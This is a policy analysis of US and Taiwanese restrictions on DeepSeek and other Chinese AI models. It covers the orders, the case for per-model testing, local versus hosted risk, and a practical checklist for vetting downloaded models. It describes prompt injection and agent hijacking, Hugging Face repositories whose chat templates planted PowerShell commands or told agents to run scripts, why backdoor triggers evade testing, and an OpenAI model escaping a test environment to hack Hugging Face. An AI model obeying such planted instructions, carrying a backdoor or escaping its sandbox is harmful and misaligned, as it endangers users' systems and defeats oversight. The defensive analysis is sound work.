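Most of DHS's reasons for this broad rule concern the hosted service. Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese law gives the authorities extensive access to companies' systems. Prompts from officials or contractors could therefore reach the Chinese government and, combined with public information, produce "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes. He also objected that DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts and may track them. But he limited this objection to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models" (quoted in Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*, 2026), so DHS evidently knew that the same models also run elsewhere.

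Mullin made one claim about flaws in the models, that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes his next sentence, in which he cites security research on DeepSeek's iPhone app as support. The research was a February 2025 report by the security firm NowSecure, according to The Vanguard USA's *DHS orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek AI products* (2026). Flaws in the app do not affect an agency that runs the weights on its own machines, and they are not evidence that the weights contain anything harmful.

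MeriTalk reports that DHS warned the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. Of the stated reasons, this one best fits the order's scope, because it applies to a local copy as much as to the app. Every language model carries this risk to some degree, so the warning supports excluding DeepSeek's models only if they are worse than the alternatives or wrong in a more dangerous way. Government testers had already compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, but the press accounts of the order do not mention DHS citing those results.

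There is also a better case for the third-party clause than the one DHS makes. An American company's product may send its customers' text to DeepSeek's API without telling them, and the clause covers that. An agency that can't easily tell where a vendor's software sends its text has some reason to refuse everything connected with DeepSeek. A blanket ban is simpler to follow, but it also forbids products that keep all their data in the United States.

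The table compares the removal clause with the reasons about data, using the most natural reading of the order.

| Use in a civilian agency | Must the agency remove it? | Could its text reach a server in China? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | Yes | Yes |
| An American product that sends prompts to DeepSeek's API | Yes | Yes |
| An American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on US servers | Probably | No, if the host keeps the data there |
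| DeepSeek's weights on the agency's own server | Probably | No, if the network blocks outside connections |
| A model trained only on text that a DeepSeek model wrote | Unclear | No, if it runs on US servers |
| Alibaba's or Moonshot's own chatbot | No | Yes, if the company runs it on servers in China |

The last row shows that the order is far from a rule based on country of origin. An agency could comply fully and still send its staff's text to another Chinese company, unless another rule prohibited it.

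The precautions DHS recommends until removal is complete also concern data. It advises agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep fuller logs and control what data leaves. These steps could catch an app that sends out prompts, but they would not show whether a local model was giving slanted answers.

DHS may have more evidence than it has published. The council's recommendation is confidential, and the House report has a classified annex. Outsiders can judge only the public reasons, which make a good case against DeepSeek's service but contain very little about its weights.

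New contract terms from the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, also address the data problem. They took effect on 19 October, the day DHS made its order public. ExecutiveGov reports that contractors may not use government data to train language models or inform advertising, and may not sell it to third parties. The terms apply to American and Chinese suppliers alike. But they rely on the supplier to keep its promise, and a Chinese company's contract with the US government would not override a demand from the Chinese government.

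### The defence and intelligence orders

The Department of War (the Pentagon) and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders requiring agencies to exclude and remove the products and services of DeepSeek and its affiliates. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the civilian order has a broader definition that also includes products others developed using DeepSeek implementations.

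The odd result is that an American company's tool built on DeepSeek's weights would have to come off Treasury computers, but might fall outside the orders for military and intelligence systems, where a hidden fault could do more damage. The difference may be deliberate, since each official can change the council's recommendation, or defence and intelligence officials may have thought their other rules were enough. Neither group explained the difference. Both orders exist only as entries in a spreadsheet on SAM.gov, and according to Crowell & Moring they include no reasons for acting against DeepSeek.

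Lawyers who advise contractors expect more orders of this kind. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, wrote on 4 December that supply-chain powers are an increasingly important tool for dealing with new security risks.

### Bills and laws in Congress

Congress first targeted the app. In February 2025 members of both parties in the House proposed barring federal employees from using DeepSeek on government devices, and a similar Senate bill followed within weeks. Late that year Congress restricted DeepSeek on intelligence systems, according to TechRadar. The restriction is probably Section 6604, which AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems* reproduces. That section requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for national security systems that intelligence agencies or their contractors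 operate. The standards must require the removal of any "covered application," a term that fits a chatbot better than a file of model weights.

The defence authorisation act for the same year went further, directing the Pentagon to keep any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, off its systems. Because the act identifies the AI by its developer, it applies more clearly to a local copy of a model than a ban on an application does.

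The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, comes closest to a rule based on country of origin. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would publish a list of AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. Federal agencies could not buy or use anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. This would remove the inconsistency of banning DeepSeek's models while allowing Alibaba's. But the list would have to name each product, so a renamed derivative could stay off it until someone traced its origin.

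### The House committees' report

The committees began their investigation in April 2026. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the developer of Cursor), and received classified briefings. They also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release on the findings, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

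The committees' fifth finding says that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is the part of their security case that bears most directly on local copies. If it is right, an agency cannot rely on testing to show that a Chinese model is safe, and has little to go on besides the developer's identity. Tests of American models have the same limit, so the case for excluding only Chinese ones also depends on the claim that Beijing has both the power and a motive to interfere with them.

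The committees also argue that the models help attackers. They warn that Zhipu's newest open-weight model is very good at building tools to exploit software flaws, and that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These dangers are serious, but they come from releasing capable weights to everyone. A federal agency that deletes its own copy does not stop attackers from using the model, and the bank attacks are not evidence that DeepSeek's model harms the people who use it.

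The same is true of the complaint about copying. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. If they are right, Washington has a reason to punish these companies and refuse to buy from them. But copying an American model doesn't make a company's own model less safe for an official who uses it to summarise a report.

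Judging by the headings of their recommendations, the committees do not seem to expect exclusion to work by itself. They also want the United States to build its own alternative, find out which models are running, share information about threats, deter illicit copying and agree on lasting rules with allies.

### Taiwan's ban and China's reply

Taiwan has a more direct reason than the United States to worry about a Chinese model's answers, because Beijing claims the island as its territory. On 3 February 2025 Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a complete ban on DeepSeek in government, which also covers public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. He cited the risk that data would reach China, censorship and bias in the model's answers, and possible copyright violations in its training data. Running the model on a server in Taipei would address only the first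 concern. Taiwan's stated reasons therefore support excluding the weights better than most of those DHS gave, even though Taiwan acted within two weeks of R1's release.

China's government rejects the restrictions as political. After the American order became public, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told Reuters that China opposes "the over-generalization of national security" and the politicisation of technology and trade. She added that China would safeguard its companies' rights. When several governments banned the app in February 2025, the ministry said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally. That assurance does not address the weights, or the main worry about the service, which is that the authorities could obtain the data legally.

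Mao's complaint is stronger against some parts of the American policy than others. Keeping officials' text off servers in China is an ordinary precaution, and China also restricts foreign technology in its own government offices. Removing an American company's product that runs on American servers needs a further reason, and DHS's published evidence about an iPhone app does not provide one.

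## The case for judging each model by tests

People who would judge each model by tests want governments to refuse a model because of how it behaves, whatever country its developer comes from. The House committees instead recommend barring every Chinese-developed model from federal systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. That ban would go well beyond the DeepSeek order and would exclude Alibaba's models whatever their test results. An agency that relied on tests might reject one Alibaba model and accept the next, and it would also have to reject an American model that failed.

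### Why origin is a poor proxy for risk

A model's country of origin is hard to define once another company has trained the model further. In a July 2026 article for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm with AI investments, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Composer 2 is a real example, since Cursor adjusted all the weights that Moonshot had trained. A rule based on origin needs a cut-off for when such a model stops being Chinese, and any cut-off would be fairly arbitrary. Testers can instead run the finished product, which includes whatever Cursor's training changed.

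Most Chinese developers and most American ones keep their training data private, so undisclosed data does not separate the two groups. Political slant does not separate them either. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2025) compared DeepSeek's slant with that of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company.

Supporters of tests often cite a break-in from July 2026. An experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company whose website distributes open-weight models. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as a hacking attempt. The company then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2, run on its own machines, to do the analysis. The case is good evidence that an American model can do serious harm and that a Chinese one can be useful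 in an emergency, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 contains nothing hidden. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which uses the case to criticise simple views of US-China relations, accepts that Chinese models could come with backdoors.

With a published standard, developers also know what to fix. DeepSeek changed its app after the Korean privacy regulator inspected it, but no such change would lift a ban based on its home country. If testers find a new kind of attack, they can add it to the standard and test every model again, including American ones.

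A single standard would still miss one risk that depends on a model's origin. In its June 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points to China's rules on reporting security flaws. If these rules give China's security services early knowledge of a model's weaknesses, a Chinese model is riskier than an American model with the same test score, because a hostile government may know more about how to exploit it.

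### The August 2026 proposal

The most detailed plan for using tests came from Daniel Remler of CNAS, who formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department. He published it in *Just Security* on 17 August 2026 as "Test, Standardize, Restrict". Three weeks earlier, Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and officials in Washington were discussing restrictions. Remler argued that a ban could not recall weights already downloaded, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The DHS order, which became public two months later, is open to that criticism.

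Remler wants the US government to work with American developers on standards for a trustworthy model. He names five properties and calls all of them measurable:

- **Susceptibility to jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Testers can count how many harmful requests succeed.
- **Susceptibility to prompt injection.** An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and testers count how often the model obeys them.
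- **Susceptibility to agent hijacking.** This is prompt injection against an agent, a model that can take actions such as sending emails. Testers can record whether the agent carries out the attacker's task.
- **Ideological alignment with a foreign adversary.** Government testers have put 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to locally hosted models, in Mandarin and English, and scored how far the answers repeated Communist Party talking points.
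- **The presence of backdoors.** A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Remler does not describe a test for this one.

The measurements would then inform thresholds, and the standards could include steps to reduce each risk. Remler gives no figures, but a standard might, for example, allow an agent to obey no more than one planted instruction in a hundred and require the host to stop it from sending email without approval. Thresholds could be looser for less sensitive work, but Remler doubts that this distinction would last, because code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

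Any model that met the standard would count as safe, whether open or closed, American or foreign. But the ideological test is less neutral than this suggests. A model that favoured its American owner's opinions would pass, because the owner is not a foreign adversary.

### What NIST can and cannot require

The standards would come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. NIST includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026. NIST already has legal authority to issue such guidelines but cannot make anyone follow them.

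Remler expects the AI model standards to become binding indirectly, as an earlier NIST document did. SP 800-171 began as guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information and is now a condition of defence contracts. Cloud providers and large business customers would adopt the model standards first, to satisfy their own customers and auditors, and federal purchasing rules would follow. Remler writes that this needs a clear directive from the commerce secretary and about $60 million a year for CAISI to pay for regular evaluations.

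Delays have been more political than technical. Remler recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The American and British governments published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), the June report on which the proposal builds, recommends a 72-hour deadline for assessing new Chinese models. That is long enough to run a prepared set of tests, but a search for something carefully hidden could take much longer.

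The standards would mainly apply to cloud providers, coding platforms and other companies that put models into products. Their customers currently get little assurance. According to Remler, Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft's documentation now states that models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". An agency that rents a Chinese model from an American cloud company may assume that the company has tested it, when the contract makes the agency responsible for testing.

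### The restrictions that would remain

Remler writes that on present evidence "no Chinese model would come close" to passing. In 2026, then, his standard and a ban by origin would reject the same models, but they differ in how a model could later be accepted. If Moonshot trained its next model to resist hijacking and corrected its slanted answers, the model could pass the standard, and outsiders could check the published results. A ban by origin would exclude that model until Moonshot was no longer a Chinese company or the government changed its policy.

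The restrictions that he would build on the results are harder to reconcile with a neutral standard. He suggests using a Commerce Department programme for information and communications technology, known as ICTS, to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. He offers two precedents:

1. In June 2024 the department prohibited Kaspersky's products because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, however well its antivirus software worked. Applied to AI, this would mean naming developers such as Moonshot on the basis of their ties to Chinese security services.
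2. In January 2025 the department prohibited certain technology in connected vehicles if the supplier was subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. For AI, test results would help determine which models, developers and uses a similar rule covered.

The Kaspersky approach is in effect a ban by origin, because no test result would matter. Under the vehicle approach, test results would matter, but only for companies already under suspicion because of their country. An American model that failed the same tests might lose customers and government contracts, but neither precedent would force it off the market. Remler also wants tighter controls on chip exports and sanctions on companies that distil American models, and neither measure depends on how safe a model is for its users.

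### Using the models that pass

The policy scholar Mark MacCarthy would treat American and Chinese models more equally. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published in Just Security two weeks before Remler's article, he proposes mandatory tests for all AI models before release and continued testing afterwards. Chinese models that passed could enter the American market, and regulators could withdraw any model if later tests revealed a flaw. He calls it protectionism to treat open Chinese models as too risky while accepting open American ones. He adds that China could hardly object to the principle, since it requires developers to submit their models to its internet regulator and pass content controls before offering them to the Chinese public.

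MacCarthy's tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. These are mostly dangers that a capable model poses to the public, but a ministry choosing a model has different concerns. A model that is useless for making weapons could still give officials slanted summaries or obey instructions hidden in an email. Remler's list is closer to what a government buyer needs to know.

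Other supporters of Chinese open models say less about testing:

- A March 2025 essay from Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford research group, says of open Chinese models, "we should use them!" It also warns that without an American alternative the world would depend on "particular choices baked into the model".
- Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that excellent open-source models "should be used". His company sells the chips that run them.
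- Schnapper-Casteras wants the United States and its allies to develop shared evaluation and security standards. He opposes a ban on private use, but accepts that the government may decline to buy particular AI products or prefer American ones.
- The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies argued in July 2026 that losing foreign models would raise start-ups' costs. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products.

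Larger companies also published a letter that month, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which favours targeted legal measures over sweeping restrictions on distillation. The security firm CrowdStrike signed the version published by Microsoft (2026), although its own research had found that politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek's R1 more likely to write insecure code. CrowdStrike evidently did not think that a flaw in one Chinese model justified restricting open weights in general. But companies that signed a letter about open weights were not endorsing any particular Chinese model, and many of them save money by using open-weight models.

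The US government has not adopted a common standard. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that American models had no detailed safety standards yet. On 4 August, White House officials told leading American developers that the government's new voluntary testing framework would leave out open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but NIST could update voluntary guidelines much more easily.

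The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). No host could honestly guarantee security without an agreed definition of it, which a standard would supply. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's Dean Ball predicting a vaguer approach, in which officials create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Companies would then avoid Chinese models without anyone having to publish evidence about them.

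### What a test can miss

The main objection to judging models by tests is that a test reveals only the problems it checks for. The House committees rely on this objection when they warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ. Uren (2026), in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, written for the legal and security publication Lawfare, calls that part of their report "a bit handwavy". He argues that any AI system has risks that are hard to detect, and that organisations should allow for them wherever a model was made.

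He cites DoorDash as an example of a company that does so. It told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files with cryptographic hashes, permits only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards. The hashes and file formats protect against tampering and ordinary malware hidden in the file, but not against behaviour that the developer trained into the weights, since the genuine file would contain it too. Distrusting the outputs is more useful, because a safeguard can block a harmful action without anyone knowing why the model proposed it.

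Uren is right that any model may have an undetected flaw, but his argument does not address the fear that Beijing might have one planted. Tests work best against accidental flaws, which turn up in ordinary use at a roughly steady rate. A model that fails on one in a thousand inputs has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, but only for inputs like those tested. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to type, and the 3,000 clean results would then be almost no evidence against a backdoor.

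Remler's claim that backdoors are measurable is therefore the most disputed part of his proposal. Testers can measure a backdoor when they know the trigger, but it is much less certain that they can find one when they don't. The June CNAS report also raises the possibility of an "inductive backdoor", a bias that arises from patterns in the training data without anyone designing it and survives later fine-tuning. The report calls for more research on how well ideological alignment persists after fine-tuning, so testers applying a standard could not yet assume that a few days of extra training had removed it.

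Tests are therefore better at rejecting models than at clearing them. An agency can reject a model that obeys hidden instructions without knowing whether it also has a backdoor. If Remler is right that every Chinese model would fail because of its visible weaknesses, the dispute about backdoors has little practical effect for now, but it would matter a great deal once a Chinese model passed every other test.

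### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Whether a government should base its rules on the host, the country or test results depends partly on how much risk it will accept and partly on questions of fact. The table shows which position each answer to those questions would strengthen.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does running a model locally remove the serious dangers? | Banning the hosted service is enough | Governments also need a rule for the weights |
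| Can someone use training to plant a behaviour that stays hidden in normal use? | The developer's motives matter, which favours exclusion by origin | Tests of normal use reveal most of what a buyer needs to know |
| Do Chinese models perform worse than comparable models on security or bias? | A common standard would reject them, with evidence | Exclusion has to rest on Beijing's power over developers |
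| Can testers find a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger? | A model could earn trust by passing tests | A clean result leaves the fear of a planted fault in place |
| Would seeing the training data show that a model is safe? | Governments could demand disclosure from every developer | Even a fully open model would need other safeguards |
| Would a ban keep the models and their derivatives out at a tolerable cost? | Exclusion is a practical precaution | Governments would do better to test and contain the models in use |

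## Does running a model locally remove the danger?

Running a model locally keeps the user's text away from the developer, but it doesn't reduce errors, bias or planted behaviour in the model's answers. Even the House committees, which want Chinese models out of federal systems, said that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

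A local copy also works without any contact with its developer. IANS reports that the committees found Chinese procurement records describing a military project that would use models from four Chinese developers on an isolated network.

Local users lose some protection. A company that hosts its own model can filter harmful requests and answers, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can monitor downloaded copies centrally, and that anyone who runs one can easily switch off filters outside the model. A ministry that switches from DeepSeek's service to a local copy has to provide its own filters and monitoring.

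### Why weights cannot open a connection

To open a network connection, a program has to request one from the operating system, which it can do only through instructions that the processor executes. The serving software (the program that loads a model and runs it) reads the weights into memory as numbers and does arithmetic with them, so the processor never executes them as instructions. In a typical step, the software multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, by a table of weights W to get a new list, y = Wx. At the end, it converts the final list into probabilities and picks a token. Different weights change the numbers in these lists, but they can't turn the multiplication into a request for a network connection.

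Other things on the same machine can make such a request, including the model file, because some formats can hold instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used for models, stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and these can call almost any function on the computer. Opening a malicious pickle file can therefore run an attacker's program before the model produces any output. Some developers also include Python code with the weights because a new design needs functions that the standard libraries lack. If the user allows this code to run, it can do anything the user's account can do.

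The serving software may have flaws of its own. A malicious file might, for example, contain a false size for a block of data, causing the software to write outside the memory it has set aside. Attackers can sometimes use such an error to run their own code.

An agent also has tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model still produces only text, but the agent's software looks for commands in that text and carries them out. If the model writes a command to fetch a web page, an ordinary program on the machine fetches the page.

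### Malicious models on public repositories

Attackers have already used several of these methods on Hugging Face. In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS published a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description and told users to start the model by running a script. The script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and used it to install a program that steals data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets on Windows computers. The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number.

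The security firm HiddenLayer had identified the fake on 7 May. It told anyone who had run a file from the repository to treat the computer as fully compromised and wipe it before logging in to anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Analysts then found six more repositories with a similar script, including one named after DeepSeek's V4 Pro and others named after Qwen models.

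In November a security researcher called Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the main campaign. The attackers added a Windows program after the weights in a GGUF file, a common format for running models on ordinary computers. The software that runs the model ignores that part of the file, so the model worked normally.

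A GGUF file can also contain a chat template, which sets how the software arranges the user's messages before the model processes them. The attackers added a hidden instruction to the template telling the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. Running the command extracted the hidden program and started it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and capture webcam images. The Russian report states that chatting with the model did not infect users unless they ran the command, although GIGAZINE's Japanese summary, *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, implies that loading the altered template was enough to run the malware.

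The other three repositories had hidden instructions telling agents with command-line access to download and run a script on their own. Düzgün could not determine what the script did.

Neither campaign relied on altered weights, and neither is evidence against the developers whose names the attackers used. A ban on Chinese models would not have stopped anyone from downloading the fake OpenAI model. Five repositories out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, but a scan detects only the kinds of tampering it was designed to detect.

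According to GIGAZINE, all five were "uncensored" models, which people have modified so that they stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues write that there are thousands of such models, and that long chains of modification make it easier for one person to introduce something harmful. An office may also choose a stranger's copy for convenience, for example because a volunteer has compressed it to fit on a laptop. The office can avoid this risk by compressing the official weights itself.

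### Checking a downloaded model

An agency can take the following steps before using a model. The early steps concern the download, and the last two limit the damage if something harmful gets through.

1. **Use the official source.** The agency follows a link from the developer's own website instead of trusting a search result or a trending list. This shows whose account published the file, unless someone has broken into the account.
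2. **Compare the cryptographic hash.** A hash is a kind of checksum that is extremely hard to forge. With the common SHA-256 method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A match shows that the agency has the file that the developer published. It does not show that the published model is benign, because a model with a planted behaviour has a valid hash too. The agency should also get the code from somewhere other than the download page if it can, since an attacker who controls the page can change both.
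3. **Verify the signature, if there is one.** The developer creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact file, even if the agency got it from another website. It proves no more than a hash about how the model behaves.
4. **Accept only a format that holds numbers.** A safetensors file starts with a short list of the tables of weights and their positions, followed by the numbers. Unlike a pickle file, it has no instructions to execute. The standard loader also rejects a file with extra bytes at the end, which is where the November attackers hid their program. This check shows that the weight file is plain data, but the chat template usually comes in a separate file that someone has to read.
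5. **Refuse bundled code.** Hugging Face's Transformers library runs a model's own Python code only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. Leaving it off means that the library uses only its own code. It would not have protected people who ran the fake Privacy Filter's script themselves, so staff also need a rule against running anything that comes with a model.
6. **Update the serving software.** An update closes the flaws that its makers have found and fixed, but not the ones they don't know about. People usually run Chinese and American models with the same serving software, so choosing an American model does not avoid this problem.
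7. **Block outbound traffic.** A firewall can refuse every outgoing connection, or the agency can simply disconnect the machine. If the block works, the text cannot leave over the network even if an earlier check missed something. A record of refused connections also shows which program tried to make them. Some serving programs send usage statistics to their makers by default, so an attempt isn't necessarily an attack.
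8. **Give the model minimal permissions.** The agency runs it under an account that can open only the files needed for the task, with no passwords or keys within reach. This proves nothing about the model. It limits what a bad answer or a hidden program can damage.

The agency has to repeat the checks on the files after every update. GIGAZINE reports that the two models containing the Windows program appeared on 14 and 16 November, but that the attackers altered the chat templates only on 26 November. An office that had tested a model on 20 November and then accepted updates automatically would have received the harmful instruction six days later. Comparing the updated file's hash with one recorded during testing would have revealed the change. Repeating these checks takes more work for a company like DoorDash, which told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families.

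A hash also does not cover anything a script fetches later. The May attackers kept their command on an outside site, so they could switch malware without changing any file in the repository.

Some of this work can be automated. Düzgün has released a free tool, GGUF Radar, that searches GGUF files for hidden programs and suspicious template instructions without running the model. It can also write a clean copy that keeps the original weights.

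National cyber security agencies give similar advice for models from any country. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in countries including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its March 2026 revision added advice on quarantining and testing AI data before internal use, and on testing whether models behave as expected. Victoria's rules require "appropriate mitigations" for a local DeepSeek model but don't define them, so departments there could start with this advice.

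### Summarising documents on a disconnected machine

Suppose a ministry downloads a Qwen model that passes every check on the file. The ministry first uses it to summarise documents on a machine with no network connection. The model has no tools, and staff bring the documents on a memory stick.

Suppose a locally run model summarizes a 60-page contract and leaves out a clause on page 41 that lets the supplier withdraw at 30 days' notice. An official writes a briefing from the summary, and the minister signs the contract without knowing about the clause. No data has left the building, and security software has raised no alarm because nothing happened that it could detect.

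Disconnecting the machine prevents none of the possible causes of the omission. It could be an ordinary mistake, a bias or a behaviour planted in training, or the supplier could have hidden an instruction to the model in the contract's text.

Running a model locally does make deliberate harm difficult to target. The developer cannot see the documents or send the model new instructions, so it would have had to build in the harmful behaviour before release, without knowing what the ministry would later ask. An outsider who hides an instruction in a document has to get the model to read that document.

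The ministry can ask for page references, compare some summaries with the originals, and have someone read the whole document before an important decision. Page references help more with false statements than with omissions, because an omission gives the reader nothing to look up. Checking everything also soon becomes impossible as the number of summaries grows. Airbnb, for example, uses a customised Qwen model to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS.

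### Writing code with access to a repository and the internet

The ministry then uses the same file, with the same hash, in a coding agent that can change the ministry's shared source code, run commands and use the internet.

The model might write insecure code, such as a login page that puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. The page works and passes its tests, and a busy reviewer approves it. After the launch, an outsider types a fragment of query language into the name field, and the database returns other people's records. Neither a firewall around the model nor tight permissions would have prevented this, because the flaw was in the code that the ministry had asked for. CrowdStrike has reported insecure code from DeepSeek's R1, so the concern is more than theoretical.

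A bad output could also be a command, such as one to install a software package whose name differs by one letter from that of a well-known package. The agent's software runs the installer, and the package, which an attacker has published, copies the access keys on the machine and sends them out. Another program opens the connection, but the model's output caused it to do so. The model might have produced the command by mistake, or by following instructions hidden in a web page, which is called agent hijacking. The three November repositories aimed at agents worked in much the same way, except that the instruction was in the model download itself.

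Restricting the agent's permissions helps a great deal against harmful commands. The ministry can let the agent work on a copy of the code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that staff delete after each task), keep keys and passwords out of it, and allow downloads only from an approved list of packages. Data theft requires both data worth taking and a way to send it out, so removing either prevents it. Insecure code requires different measures, such as security scans and careful review by a programmer before the code is used.

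DoorDash checks a model's files (hashes and secure formats) and treats its outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, according to the safeguards quoted in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). Only the second safeguard would help in this example, because the ministry's file has already passed every check.

DoorDash's own use of Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model, shows where this becomes harder. According to IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*, DoorDash gave the lower-level work in its internal code reviews to Kimi and the more difficult tasks to an American model. It said this combination cost less and performed better than its earlier set-up. But the worst thing a reviewing model can do is fail to mention a flaw, and a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions wouldn't catch an omission. DoorDash would need another reviewer, human or machine, to find the flaws Kimi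 didn't report.

### Renting the model from another company

Many organisations that say they run a Chinese model "in the United States" rent access to it from another company. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer such models. Airbnb's Qwen models run on a US-based provider's infrastructure, as Bot Mutiny reported, so another company's machines handle messages from Airbnb's customers.

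Encryption protects prompts on their way to the host's servers, but the host normally has to process them in readable form. A contract can forbid the host to keep the text or train on it, though the customer usually cannot verify that the host complies. The committees' statement on data is about the risk of it reaching China, but a ministry may not want an American cloud company to have its text either.

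The choice of host also affects which government can demand the text. An American agency that uses an American host stays under its own country's law. A Czech ministry using the same host would avoid Chinese jurisdiction but be subject to some American jurisdiction, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad.

The customer also can no longer check the file, because it cannot calculate the hash of weights on someone else's server. The host may run a compressed version or different settings to save money, so results from a test on the official download may not hold for the rented model. The customer can ask for a written commitment to a particular version and test the hosted model, but it has to trust the host to maintain the serving software.

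A coding agent usually runs commands on the customer's computers, even when another company hosts the model. For example, a server in Virginia returns text, and the agent's software on the ministry's network carries out the commands in it. A harmful command from the hosted model can do as much damage as one from a local copy, so the ministry still has to restrict what the agent can reach.

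## Can training data plant a hidden behaviour?

Researchers have repeatedly trained language models that behave normally until a particular word or circumstance appears in the input, and then write insecure code, produce gibberish or run an attacker's command. These experiments show that someone could plant such a backdoor, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted one in a model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other developer.

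### How a model learns a trigger

Models routinely learn to respond differently to different inputs. A model trained on enough French and English text answers a French question in French, although no programmer wrote a rule for this. A backdoor is the same kind of learned response, but the input that sets it off, called the trigger, almost never occurs in ordinary use. The training data contains some examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and far more examples without the trigger that show good behaviour.

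The average error during training has two parts:

L = (1 − p)·L_ordinary + p·L_trigger

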